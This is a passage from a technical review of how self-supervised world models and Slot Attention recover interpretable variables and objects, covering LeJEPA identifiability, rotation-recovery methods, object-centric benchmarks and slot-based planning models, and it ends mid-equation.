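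The encoder also needs enough outputs. In a world with eight variables, an encoder with fewer outputs kept some variables nearly intact and lost most of the rest. A person could understand every output of such an encoder and still miss part of the state.

### Why planning does not favour readable variables

A planner compares action sequences by their cost. The fourth theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* covers costs that stay the same under every rotation of the state, such as the distance to a goal. If $h(z) = Qz$ and the planner knows how actions change the state, planning with the learned variables gives the same best actions and cost as planning with the true ones.

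Suppose the planner needs to increase the square's size by 0.6 and its position by 0.8, in standardized units. The distance to the goal is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. In the rotated variables, it has to change $a$ by 0.99 and $b$ by −0.14, and the distance is still 1. Straight paths stay straight under the rotation, and the same actions follow them. The planner does equally well even if no one can interpret $a$ and $b$, so training for better planning does not favor separating size from position.

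In the robot-arm experiment, the team planned movements as straight lines from start to goal in the learned variables and measured how efficient the movements were. Over 30 random pairs of start and goal, planning with the encoder trained on bell-curve data worked about as well as planning with the true joint angles. Planning with the encoder trained on the recordings worked less well.

The theorem does not cover a cost that weights the variables differently. If errors in position count four times as much as errors in size, the squared cost of the gap above is 0.36 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.92. The same formula applied to $a$ and $b$ gives 1.06, which is wrong. But such a cost puts only weak pressure on a system to learn separate variables, because the system can rewrite the cost in terms of $a$ and $b$, or learn it that way from the start. Stronger pressure arises when some part of the system can use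 only a few variables at a time.

### Using pixels to undo the rotation

*DSReg* describes a method for rotating a LeJEPA representation to recover the individual latent variables, based on how observations depend on them. Each true variable has a footprint, the set of pixels it affects in at least some states. The method assumes that no two variables have the same footprint and that effects never cancel exactly when variables mix.

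Mixing can be detected by counting affected pixels, as in the framework of Matthes and colleagues. If a lamp affects all 100 pixels of a small picture and a ball affects 20 of them, a rotation that mixes the two raises the total from 120 to 200, because each mixed variable affects all 100 pixels. According to the theorem, the rotation with the fewest effects recovers every variable up to order and sign. Several earlier conditions based on sparse effects exclude cases like this one, where one variable affects only pixels that another also affects.

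Counting effects exactly is difficult, so the practical method works as follows:

1. Train the encoder as usual, standardize its variables and freeze it.
2. Choose a number $m$ of sample points. Around each, use neighbouring observations to estimate a table $B_a$ of how the pixels respond to the learned variables.
3. Find the rotation $R$ that minimizes the average sum of absolute responses:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\|B_a R^\top\|_1$$

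No step needs labels or a decoder. The rotation works as well after training as during it. On a version of 3DShapes whose factors follow a bell curve, the mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.64 to 0.92 either way. On pictures of eight objects moving in separate lanes, it rose from 0.59 to 0.96, about as high as a rotation fitted with the true labels could reach. The linear readout score stayed at 0.92.

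Separating the variables helps when a module can use only a few of them. One test used a handful of labelled examples to pick one learned variable for each factor and fit a scale to it. On the moving objects, this explained 90% of the variance after the rotation, but before it the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The rotation also reduced the error of a linear control model that could use only two inputs for each prediction, from 0.63 to 0.52. A designer who wants readable variables could therefore limit how many variables each downstream module can use, so that separation helps the system as well as the person reading it.

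These benchmarks suit the method because each moving object has its own lane and therefore its own pixels. The theorem does not cover two balls that can both roll anywhere, because they can affect the same pixels. Nor does it cover the size and horizontal position of the white square, which affect practically the same pixels over many pictures. In such cases, the practical penalty may even be lower for different variables. Suppose half the square's side length and the position of its centre have equal variance. A pixel on the left or right edge then responds equally to both, with total strength 2, and a pixel on the top or bottom edge responds only to size, with strength 1. The total over the four edges is 6. After the 45-degree rotation, every edge contributes 1.41 and the total is 5.66, so the penalty is lower for $a$ and $b$. In these units, $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the right and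 left edges, apart from scale and sign. A person can read these variables but might not have expected them.

Pairs of pictures can help separate variables whose footprints coincide. *SplitJEPA* adds such pairs to a LeJEPA-style objective and requires one block of variables to have the same values for both pictures in a pair. If the two pictures always share size but differ in position, a variable in that block can meet this requirement only if it contains no information about position. Because the remaining ambiguity is a rotation, the other block then can't contain information about size. With one variable in each block, this recovers both variables up to sign, but variables within a larger block can still be mixed with one another.

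In a synthetic test, the method reduced the influence of the varying factors on the shared block from 0.33 to 0.003, where 0 means no influence. Shuffling the pairs raised it to 1.06. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a cube, a controller based on LeJEPA succeeded 25% of the time after the camera was moved, compared with 72% for one based on the shared block. A controller that used both blocks reached 75%, so discarding the varying factors can't fully explain the gain. Someone must also supply the pairs, and the choice of pairs determines which factors count as shared.

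### What an agent can learn by acting

An agent can create informative changes itself. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extend the LeJEPA result to a world where the next state is $Az + Ba$ plus noise. Here $z$ is the current state and $a$ now stands for the action. They prove that prediction can recover both the state and the effects of actions, but still only up to a common rotation.

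One of their two conditions is that the agent's actions vary even when the state stays the same. Suppose the next state is $0.5z + 0.3a$ on average, and the agent always chooses $a = z$. It then observes only $0.8z$ and can't tell how much of the change its action caused. Adding random variation of variance $\sigma^2$ to the actions makes the effects identifiable, but a model with a small prediction error on familiar behaviour can still have an error $1/\sigma^2$ times as large, or larger, on other actions. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that factor is 100. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents without such variation predicted the results of their usual actions well but those of other actions badly, so they also made worse plans.

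The other condition is that no direction of the state is much less predictable than the rest. If the current state and action predict 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction, they must predict more than 0.9² = 81% in the least predictable one. Otherwise, the proof doesn't rule out a curved function of an easily predicted variable taking the place of one that is harder to predict. The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary, since errors changed smoothly as the experiments crossed the threshold.

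Actions can also remove the rotation if they change each variable's dynamics in enough different ways. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove this for a JEPA that predicts a distribution over next states and keeps as much information as possible. With $d$ variables, the agent needs $2d+1$ suitably different actions, so it needs five if the variables are size and position. The variables can then be recovered up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. The action serves as an auxiliary variable, as in the earlier work by Khemakhem and colleagues.

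For example, suppose the noise in size and position normally has variance 1 each, so the noise in their 45-degree mixtures is independent. If an action makes position less predictable by raising its noise variance to 4, the noise in the mixtures has a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A model that treats the mixtures as independent then predicts worse than one that uses size and position. In Zhang and colleagues' world, actions shift the average next state but never change the noise, so it does not meet this condition.

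In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when actions could change only the average or only the noise. Their method also matched individual variables better than two other JEPA-style models in four visual control environments. In one environment, a competing model kept nearly all the information about the state, with a nonlinear readout score of 0.989, but its mean correlation coefficient was 0.485.

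Actions can also reveal factors that they leave unchanged. Weighing an object does not change its mass, but the result depends on its mass and not on its charge. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) build a VAE around such experiments. One encoder takes the observation as input, while another takes the action and adds noise to every latent variable that isn't needed to predict the outcome.

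Their theorem applies to representations that use no more variables for each experiment than its outcome requires. It guarantees that the variables shared by several experiments separate from the rest. Suppose one experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, another measures the electric force, and a combined experiment measures both. The gravitational and combined experiments share mass, and the electric and combined experiments share charge, so both variables separate. Without the electric experiment, only mass is sure to separate, because a representation could replace charge with the sum of mass and charge and explain the outcomes equally well.

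The choice of experiments also determines which variables the model finds. In a simulation, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues let the model observe an object's path after a collision, which depends on its mass, and its path in an electric field, which depends on the ratio of charge to mass. The model learned mass and the ratio instead of mass and charge. When a strong magnetic field made both paths depend on both properties, the model's two variables became mixtures of mass and charge. To get a variable for charge alone, the experimenter would have to add an action whose outcome depends only on charge.

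## Slot Attention, from synthetic scenes to real video

Slot Attention is a network module that groups features by object, which LeJEPA does not do with its variables. It turns the features of a picture into a small set of slots, ideally one per object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for rendered scenes of simple shapes, and most later object-centric models build on it.

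### How the slots divide up a picture

The module sits between an encoder and a decoder. A picture passes through the whole model in seven steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into $N$ feature vectors $x_i$, each of which describes one small region and its position.
2. The program draws $K$ starting slots $s_j$ at random from a single bell-curve distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training.
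3. It computes how well each slot matches each feature, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 over the slots.
4. For each slot, it averages the features, weighted by the slot's shares.
5. A small recurrent network computes the slot's new value from its old value and this average.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, usually for three rounds in total.
7. The decoder draws a separate picture and mask from each slot, and the program blends the pictures into one.

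In formulas, with learned linear maps $k$, $q$ and $v$ into $D$ dimensions, steps 3 and 4 are

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}}.$$

The sum in the denominator of $A_{ij}$ runs over the slots. In ordinary attention it would run over the features, and several slots could concentrate on the same region. Here, a larger share of a feature's attention for one slot leaves less for the others, which Locatello and colleagues describe as competition.

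Suppose a picture has only three regions, and each region's feature is a pair of numbers for how red and how blue it is. Two regions, (4, 0) and (3, 1), belong to a red ball, and the third, (0, 4), belongs to a blue one. The two slots start at A = (1, 0.5) and B = (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the linear maps change nothing and that each slot's average replaces its old value.

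| Feature | Scores for A and B | Shares of A and B | Weight in A's average | Weight in B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.83, 1.41 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| (3, 1) | 2.47, 1.77 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| (0, 4) | 1.41, 2.83 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

After this round, A is (3.13, 0.87) and B is (1.33, 2.67). In the second round, A's shares of the three features are 0.99, 0.93 and 0.01, which moves A to (3.51, 0.49), almost exactly the average of the two red regions. B moves to (0.23, 3.77), close to the blue region, so the small difference at the start has grown into a division by object.

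The random start is necessary because if A and B had begun with the same values, they would have received equal shares in every round and stayed identical. Because all slots draw their starting values from the same distribution, any slot can end up with any object, and a user can run a trained model with more slots than it had in training.

The decoder draws a picture $\hat{x}_j$ and a mask $m_j$ from each slot, and the masks add up to 1 at every pixel. The final picture is $\hat{x} = \sum_j m_j \odot \hat{x}_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and training reduces its squared error against the input. Nothing in this objective refers to objects. The designers chose the number of slots, their shared format, the competition between them and the separate decoding. Given these choices, the slots match objects only if splitting a picture by object is the easiest way to redraw it. The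 proofs that objects are identifiable don't cover decoders with such masks.

### The foreground adjusted Rand index and the first results

To score a division, researchers compare the masks with the true outlines of the objects. The usual measure, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), looks at every pair among the $n$ pixels that lie on objects. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that lie on the same true object, $P$ the number that fall in the same predicted segment, and $S$ the number for which both hold. Then

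$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\frac{1}{2}(T + P) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{T\,P}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

$E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance, so a random division scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Papers usually report this score multiplied by 100.

With two objects of four pixels each, $T$ is 12. If the model finds the first object but splits the second in half, $P$ and $S$ are both 8, $E$ is 3.43, and the score is 0.70. If it puts both objects in one segment, the score is 0. The measure ignores the background, so if one object is on the left and the other on the right, cutting the picture down the middle scores 1, even though neither mask fits its object.

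On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8 out of 100. It scored 91.3 on scenes with several dSprites shapes and 99.5 on Tetrominoes, pictures of three block shapes. IODINE, an earlier slot model, had scored 98.8, 76.7 and 99.2 on the same three datasets, but took about seven days to train on CLEVR6, compared with one for Slot Attention. Replacing the Slot Attention module with an ordinary network that output the slots in a fixed order lowered the scores to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1, so much of the performance came from the competition between slots and their interchangeable format.

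The early results also showed weaknesses. One of five runs on Tetrominoes cut the pictures into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left it out of the average. The score on dSprites dropped to 69.4 when the shapes were white on black, so colour could not help separate them. The score on a grey version of CLEVR6 stayed high, at 98.5, but its solids still differ in shade. The team expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

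### Why pixels fail on photographs and what replaced them

Slot Attention struggled with more realistic images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) tested it on MOVi, which contains rendered scenes of scanned household objects in front of realistic backgrounds, and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It did about as well on MOVi as cutting every picture into a fixed grid of blocks, and its masks on COCO barely corresponded to the objects.

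Their explanation is that the quickest way to reduce pixel error during training is to get the colours roughly right, region by region. If every object has a single colour, this also separates the objects. But a person in a striped shirt and dark trousers has several colours, one of which may match the wall, so grouping by colour reduces the error without finding the person. Even with a large pretrained network as the encoder, training on pixels produced striped masks.

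So their method, DINOSAUR, trains the slots to reproduce features instead of pixels. It first runs the photograph through DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, which cuts the picture into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. Training then minimizes $\|y - h\|^2$, where $h$ is these feature vectors and $y$ is the decoder's output. DINO's features are similar across the patches of one object, even where the colours differ, so a slot needs less information to reproduce the features of the whole person than those of a mix of shirt and wall.

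The target seems to matter more than the encoder, because an encoder trained from scratch worked about as well as DINO. Features from three other self-supervised networks also worked as targets, and the four kinds of target gave FG-ARI scores between 37.7 and 40.9 on COCO. DINOSAUR was the first slot model to find objects in unrestricted photographs without labels, but these scores are far below those on CLEVR6.

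DINOSAUR is unsupervised, since it uses no labels at any stage, but it doesn't learn objects from scratch. Simple clustering of DINO's features already found objects better than the older slot models did, so much of the grouping was present before slot training began. DINO learned from ImageNet by giving similar features to different views of the same photograph. People chose those photographs, most of which have one dominant object, and the two views usually show the same thing. The data and the training task thus supply some of the preference for objects that Slot Attention's architecture could not provide on photographs. *FORLA* (2025) reports that recent applications of Slot Attention to photographs all still use large pretrained networks and reconstruct features.

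### A variable number of slots

The number of slots is also a design choice, and a fixed number suits few photographs. If a model has seven slots and an image has three objects, four slots are surplus. Zhao, Kannala and colleagues (2025), in *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, attribute many split objects to surplus slots, which take over parts of an object that one slot should represent whole. Removing the surplus slots at the end helps little, because they have already distorted the others. Zhao and colleagues instead merge similar slots, then run another round of attention with those that remain.

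Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, start with more slots than any picture should need, 33 for COCO, and select among them during training. They rate each slot by how much of its attention falls on the patches where it has the largest share:

$$Q_j = \frac{\sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ has the largest share}} A_{ij}}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

In the first round of the example with the two balls, slot A has the largest share of the two red regions, so its quality is (0.80 + 0.67)/1.67 = 0.88. Slot B scores 0.80/1.33 = 0.60, because 40% of its attention falls on the red ball. QASA adds slots in order of quality, skips those that mostly repeat what it has already covered, and stops when the chosen slots account for 80% of the patches. It uses only these slots in the reconstruction. After training, all 33 slots compete again, but many end up with no patches, so the number in use varies between pictures.

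Ouyang and colleagues report mean best overlap instead of FG-ARI, because FG-ARI ignores the background and imprecise edges. For each true object, they take the predicted mask that fits it best and divide the number of pixels the two share by the number that either covers, then average over objects. On COCO, QASA scores 36.7 out of 100, compared with 31.6 for DINOSAUR and 35.0 for SPOT, a strong successor with a fixed number of slots. Without the selection step, the same model with 33 slots scores only 25.5.

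Objects are also easier to identify from QASA's slots than from DINOSAUR's. Ouyang and colleagues trained a linear predictor, which uses weighted sums of a slot's entries, to name the object in each slot. It was right 57.3% of the time for QASA and 39.7% for DINOSAUR. Training this predictor requires labels.

QASA did slightly worse than SPOT on the MOVi scenes. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the number of objects varies less there, so a well-chosen fixed number is useful information. QASA also uses some information of this kind, since they set its maximum from the largest number of annotated objects in a COCO picture. But this probably matters little, because the score on the MOVi scenes with the most objects hardly changed when they raised the maximum from 30 to 64.

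### Keeping the same slot on the same object

In a video, each slot should also stay with the same object from frame to frame. Otherwise, a label someone gives a slot may be wrong a second later. Most video methods pass slots from one frame to the next, but two objects can still swap slots, especially when they move fast or pass behind something.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, attribute part of the problem to using one vector for two purposes. A slot has to change with every frame to reconstruct a turning deer, but it has to stay the same to keep track of the deer. Their model therefore gives each slot two vectors. A local state reconstructs the current frame's features. An identity state gradually absorbs information from the local state, and is trained to stay similar from one frame to the next and to differ from other slots' identity states. The training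 signal for identity does not reach the local state, so the two goals no longer constrain the same vector.

They also found a fault in the averaging step. Suppose a deer disappears behind a tree and its slot gets a share of only 0.05 in each of 20 patches. Dividing by the slot's total, as the formula for $u_j$ does, still produces a full-strength average of patches that belong to other things. To fix this, Tran and colleagues multiply each weight by the square root of the slot's share. A slot with shares of 0.05 receives an update at 22% strength, while one with shares of 0.95 keeps 97%.

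On YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos, the method reached an FG-ARI of 70.1, compared with 63.0 for the next best method. This score was computed over whole videos, so it drops if slots swap objects partway through. Mean best overlap rose from 39.4 to 45.8. The advantage was smaller on rendered videos, and on one of the two rendered sets a competing method had a slightly higher FG-ARI.

The two vectors are only partly separated. Across 250 rendered videos, the local state varied 1.33 times as much as the identity state, so the identity state still changes considerably while it follows an object. The model also has a fixed number of slots, depends on a frozen pretrained encoder, and can lose an object that stays hidden for a long time.

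### Objects that slots split, merge or share

Slots can also merge objects, and Seitzer and colleagues found that the choice of decoder affects this. One of their decoders processes each slot separately and tends to keep individual objects apart. The other generates the whole picture's features in sequence, with access to all the slots, and tends to put related things, such as several animals of one kind, in the same slot. Sequential decoders give tighter masks, and both SPOT and the better version of QASA use one.

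Backgrounds can also take up too many slots. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to slots still depending too much on colour and texture. If a lawn has light and dark areas, the model may use several slots for the lawn and have too few left for the things on it. Tian and colleagues add a separately trained indicator of foreground and background, which again needs no labels.

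A method can improve on one score and get worse on another. On COCO, Zhao and colleagues improved on DINOSAUR in both FG-ARI, from 37.0 to 42.7, and mean best overlap, from 28.3 to 32.8. On ClevrTex, which has solids with complicated textures, mean best overlap rose from 53.3 to 64.2, but FG-ARI fell from 89.4 to 80.5. The masks fit the objects more tightly, but the model apparently assigned more pixels to the wrong object.

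A slot's mask can also mislead someone who wants to read the slots. It shows where the slot is active, but the information about that object may be spread over several slots. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, point out that the usual tests miss this. A model can mask a dog perfectly and answer a question about the dog correctly while relying on a slot whose mask covers the sofa. They propose a score that first finds the slots that most influence the answer, then checks whether those slots' masks cover the right objects.

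### Segmentation models find objects better

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that the field's central task is largely solved, but not by slots. Class-agnostic segmentation models learn from example masks to outline whatever is in a picture, without naming it. The comparison covered two of them, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), and several slot models, of which FT-Dinosaur, a version of DINOSAUR with a fine-tuned encoder, did best overall:

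| Model | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, best overlap | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Dinosaur | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

MOVi-C scenes have 3 to 10 objects, and MOVi-E scenes have 11 to 23. FT-Dinosaur had trained on MOVi, but neither segmentation model had. On MOVi-C, the difference in FG-ARI is small and the difference in overlap is large, so part of the advantage is probably sharper edges, since slot models usually compute their masks on a coarse grid of patches. On the more crowded MOVi-E scenes, HQES also leads by 16 points in FG-ARI, which sharper edges alone can't explain. In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, SPOT reaches a higher overlap than FT-Dinosaur, with 47.3 on MOVi-C and 40.1 on MOVi-E, but still well below HQES.

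Once a segmentation model has found the objects, one can cut each out, put it on a grey background and encode it separately. This gives each object its own vector, almost unaffected by its surroundings. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds sometimes appear over water and water birds over land, which misleads classifiers that rely on the background. On the hardest group of pictures, the image classifier CLIP was 83.6% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 92.1% with cut-outs from FT-Dinosaur and 96.0% with those from HQES.

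However, these figures depend on knowing the correct label, which a real user would not have. To decide which cut-out showed the bird, the program picked the one to which CLIP gave the highest probability of that label. Choosing the relevant object had become harder than finding the objects. With a rule that doesn't use the label, the figures fell to 83.8% and 86.8%. On another set of pictures, the same rule with HQES scored 88.6%, compared with 91.9% using no masks at all.

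Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels when good masks are available. They add that infants don't learn from still pictures alone either, but also use motion and depth. This is hard to fault as engineering advice, but HQES learned from 151,000 pictures in which the objects were already outlined, so its masks reflect what the people who drew the outlines counted as objects. It can't show whether a system that organizes its own world model would arrive at the same objects. Its masks also divide a picture, not the variables inside another network.

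### Object binding without slots

Large vision transformers may group patches into objects without any slots. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, took the feature vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and trained a small classifier, or probe, to decide whether the patches belong to the same object. The transformer itself stayed unchanged. The most successful probe had the form

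$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the features into a space with far fewer dimensions. With DINOv2, a successor to DINO, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%.

The probe also did better than one that predicted each patch's class and compared the predictions, so the features encode more than an object's class. In one picture, the probe separated overlapping deer. When Li and colleagues removed the signal from the network's activations, the network did worse at other tasks, which suggests that the network uses the signal.

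The result depends on the training task as well as the architecture. The probe was right for 84.2% of pairs with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9% with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. But it was right for 76.3% with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that training which gives the same object similar features in different views, or associates it with a word, also links the object's patches to one another.

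A high average can hide a weak grasp of objects, because two random patches of one object are usually neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the average probability of "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 steps apart. The decline roughly follows

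$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

On COCO, the range $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ about 0.43. Singal considers the decline with distance expected, because nearby patches have similar features in any network, and gives more weight to the floor. The floor seems to reflect an object's class more than its identity. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, while a simple comparison of feature similarity showed only about half that gap. The probe may therefore classify two zebras at opposite ends of a picture as parts of one object.

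Li and colleagues have shown that a network can acquire information about objects without slots, and Singal has shown that this information is uneven. For someone who wants to read the network, the form of the information matters as much as its accuracy. A slot is a place to look up an object. The network without slots encodes only a relation between pairs of patches, and extracting it took a probe trained afterwards on pictures with labelled objects, so the network is not readable by design.

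Competition between slots may add some grouping beyond what the pretrained features already contain. If slot models simply collected the grouping in those features, MAE should have been a poor target for DINOSAUR. But in tests by Seitzer and colleagues, MAE's features gave a mean best overlap of 28.1, compared with 27.9 for DINO's, and an FG-ARI only three points lower. This is only a hint, because the networks differed in size and both scored low.

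### What slots are good for

Defenders of slots can argue that dividing a scene into objects makes new combinations easier to handle, even if other methods draw better outlines. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with questions about rendered scenes. In one of its three visual worlds, shape, size and material combine into 192 kinds of object. The researchers reserved a fifth of these for testing and trained models on the rest, or on about half or a quarter of the rest to make the task harder. A model might be trained on metal cubes and wooden spheres, then tested on wooden cubes, which were absent from its training data.

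A transformer answered the questions from either DINOv2's 256 patch features or seven slots that a DINOSAUR model had computed from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about new combinations in this world:

| Answering network | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | DINOv2 patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | DINOv2 patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
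| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

With the small network, slots clearly outperform patches. With the larger network, their advantage shrinks to three points at medium difficulty and disappears at the hard level, while patches do better at the easy level, apparently because the larger network can do much of the grouping itself. In the other two worlds, slots added at most 1.6 points with the small network and did about as well as patches or slightly worse with the large one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help when data, variety or computing power is limited.

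A shorter input alone doesn't explain the benefit. When the team compressed the patches to seven vectors with ordinary attention, the small network did slightly worse than with all the patches, and with seven cluster averages it did much worse. The slot models had also trained on pictures from each test world, while DINOv2 had not, and this may explain some of the benefit.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on photographs by connecting slot models to a language model. On GQA, a set of questions about the things in a picture and their relations, the language model answered 61.8% correctly with 196 DINOv2 patches and 58.3% with seven slots from the best slot model. It still answered 40.3% correctly with random noise in place of the picture, so the seven slots kept about five sixths of the patches' gain over noise. Seven slots are also much easier for a person to inspect than 196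 patches, but the patches did better on all five sets of questions.

Rubinstein and colleagues complained in 2025 that there was little evidence for the promised benefits of object-centric learning. The newer tests provide some evidence that slots are a compact format that a small network can use easily, but they don't show that machines need slots to understand scenes.

### When a car also has wheels

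All the scores so far assume a correct list of objects. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels, 800 for the body and 50 for each of four visible wheels, and a model gives the whole car one slot. If the annotators outlined the car as one object, the mean best overlap is 1. If they outlined the body and the wheels separately, the same slot has an overlap of 0.8 with the body and 0.05 with each wheel, so the mean is 0.2.

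In practice, the number of slots often determines whether a model splits objects into parts or keeps them whole, as Seitzer and colleagues found with DINOSAUR. When a method adapts the number of slots, the division depends on other settings, such as how much of the picture the chosen slots must cover. Some of the "split objects" that researchers count as errors may therefore be reasonable divisions at a finer level of detail, though a car cut in half through the door is an error at any level.

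Pretrained transformers don't settle whether a part or the whole counts as the object either. Singal used images with both parts and wholes labeled, and found that the probe joins a handle to its mug as readily as it joins two patches of the mug. That is right if the object is the mug, but wrong if the goal is to find the handle. A single yes-or-no relation can't express both, and neither can a flat set of slots, because it can't record that one slot is part of another.

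Motion can define objects without relying on annotators, since things that move together can be grouped as one object. By this criterion, a passing car is one object, although its wheels also turn. When a mechanic takes a wheel off, the wheel becomes a separate object. Both divisions are right for their situation, so a useful model would have to change how it divides a scene when the task changes. Seitzer and colleagues call this an open problem and say that a model should choose the level of detail by itself while still letting people control it.

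## World models built from objects, and who names the variables

A slot-based world model takes the slots of the current video frame as its state and computes the slots of the next frame, so its predictions stay divided by object. It works in three stages:

1. **Encode.** A slot encoder, usually a form of Slot Attention, turns the frame at time $t$ into slots $s_t^1, \dots, s_t^N$.
2. **Predict.** A transformer computes each next slot from the slot itself, the other slots and the agent's action $a_t$, if there is an agent:

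$$\hat{s}_{t+1}^{\,i} = f\left(s_t^i,\ \{s_t^j\}_{j \neq i},\ a_t\right)$$

3. **Decode or plan.** A decoder draws the predicted slots as a picture, or a planner compares them with the slots of a goal picture.

The model applies the same function $f$ to every slot and predicts further ahead by feeding its predictions back in. Usually $f$ takes several past frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast things move. The model can predict the motion of a ball rolling alone from that ball's slot, but if the ball is about to hit a second one, the prediction also has to depend on the second ball's slot.

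*SlotFormer* (2022) used a transformer in this way to simulate videos many frames ahead, after a separate stage of training had produced the slots. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding solids with questions about them. A second network answered the questions from the predicted slots. It got 79.4% right overall and 47.3% right on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object. When Nam and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that compares decoded pictures with real ones, the scores fell to 44.9% overall and 11.1% on counterfactual questions.

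### Hiding objects during training

A predictor can do well most of the time by continuing each object's own motion, since collisions are rare. Nam and colleagues therefore hide some objects' slots while training their model, C-JEPA. For a hidden object, the predictor receives only the slot from the earliest frame, which identifies the object, and must predict the rest of its path from the other slots. Like other JEPAs, the model has no decoder.

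On CLEVRER, hiding four of seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four reduced accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%.

Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor can't minimize its error on a hidden object if it ignores information in the other slots that is needed to infer that object's state. They note that this information need not be causal. If an unseen hand pushes two balls at once, each ball's path helps to predict the other's, but neither ball moves the other. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains with interventions instead of masking, but it doesn't recover causal variables from pixels either.

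Nam and colleagues also tested planning on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The comparison model without objects, DINO-WM, predicts the features of 196 image patches:

| Model | Numbers in the input | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM's predictor, slots | 768 | 60.7% |
| C-JEPA without hidden slots | 768 | 76.0% |
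| C-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Slots alone made planning much worse, but the new training method recovered most of the lost performance. The main benefit was speed. C-JEPA took 673 seconds to plan 50 attempts, while DINO-WM took 5,763.

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, offer a different explanation for the recovery. The slots in C-JEPA's encoder often split objects or mix them with the background. With an encoder that separates objects more cleanly, a model without hidden slots reached 84.7%, about the same as the 85.3% they measured for the full C-JEPA method. Hiding slots helped only when the encoder was poor and the model also received readings of the robot's own position. This suggests that, on this task, hiding slots made the model rely on those readings more than on interactions between objects. This explanation doesn't account for the gain on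 CLEVRER, where there is no robot.

Nazirjonov and colleagues also trained world models on slots from successive stages of the encoder's training. Planning success rose with the foreground adjusted Rand index (correlation 0.96) until both levelled off. An encoder improves in many ways as it trains, so cleaner object boundaries may not be the only cause. On a second task, success levelled off early. The slot model performed best when the researchers changed the colours of objects, with DINO-WM close to it, but every model failed when they changed the shapes.

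### Robot tasks with and without slots

Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, compare the same planning method with and without slots. Their model describes a scene with four slots of 128 numbers each. To plan, it adjusts a sequence of actions to minimize the distance between the predicted slots and those of a goal picture,

$$\mathcal{J} = \|\hat{S}_{t+H} - S_{\text{goal}}\|^2,$$

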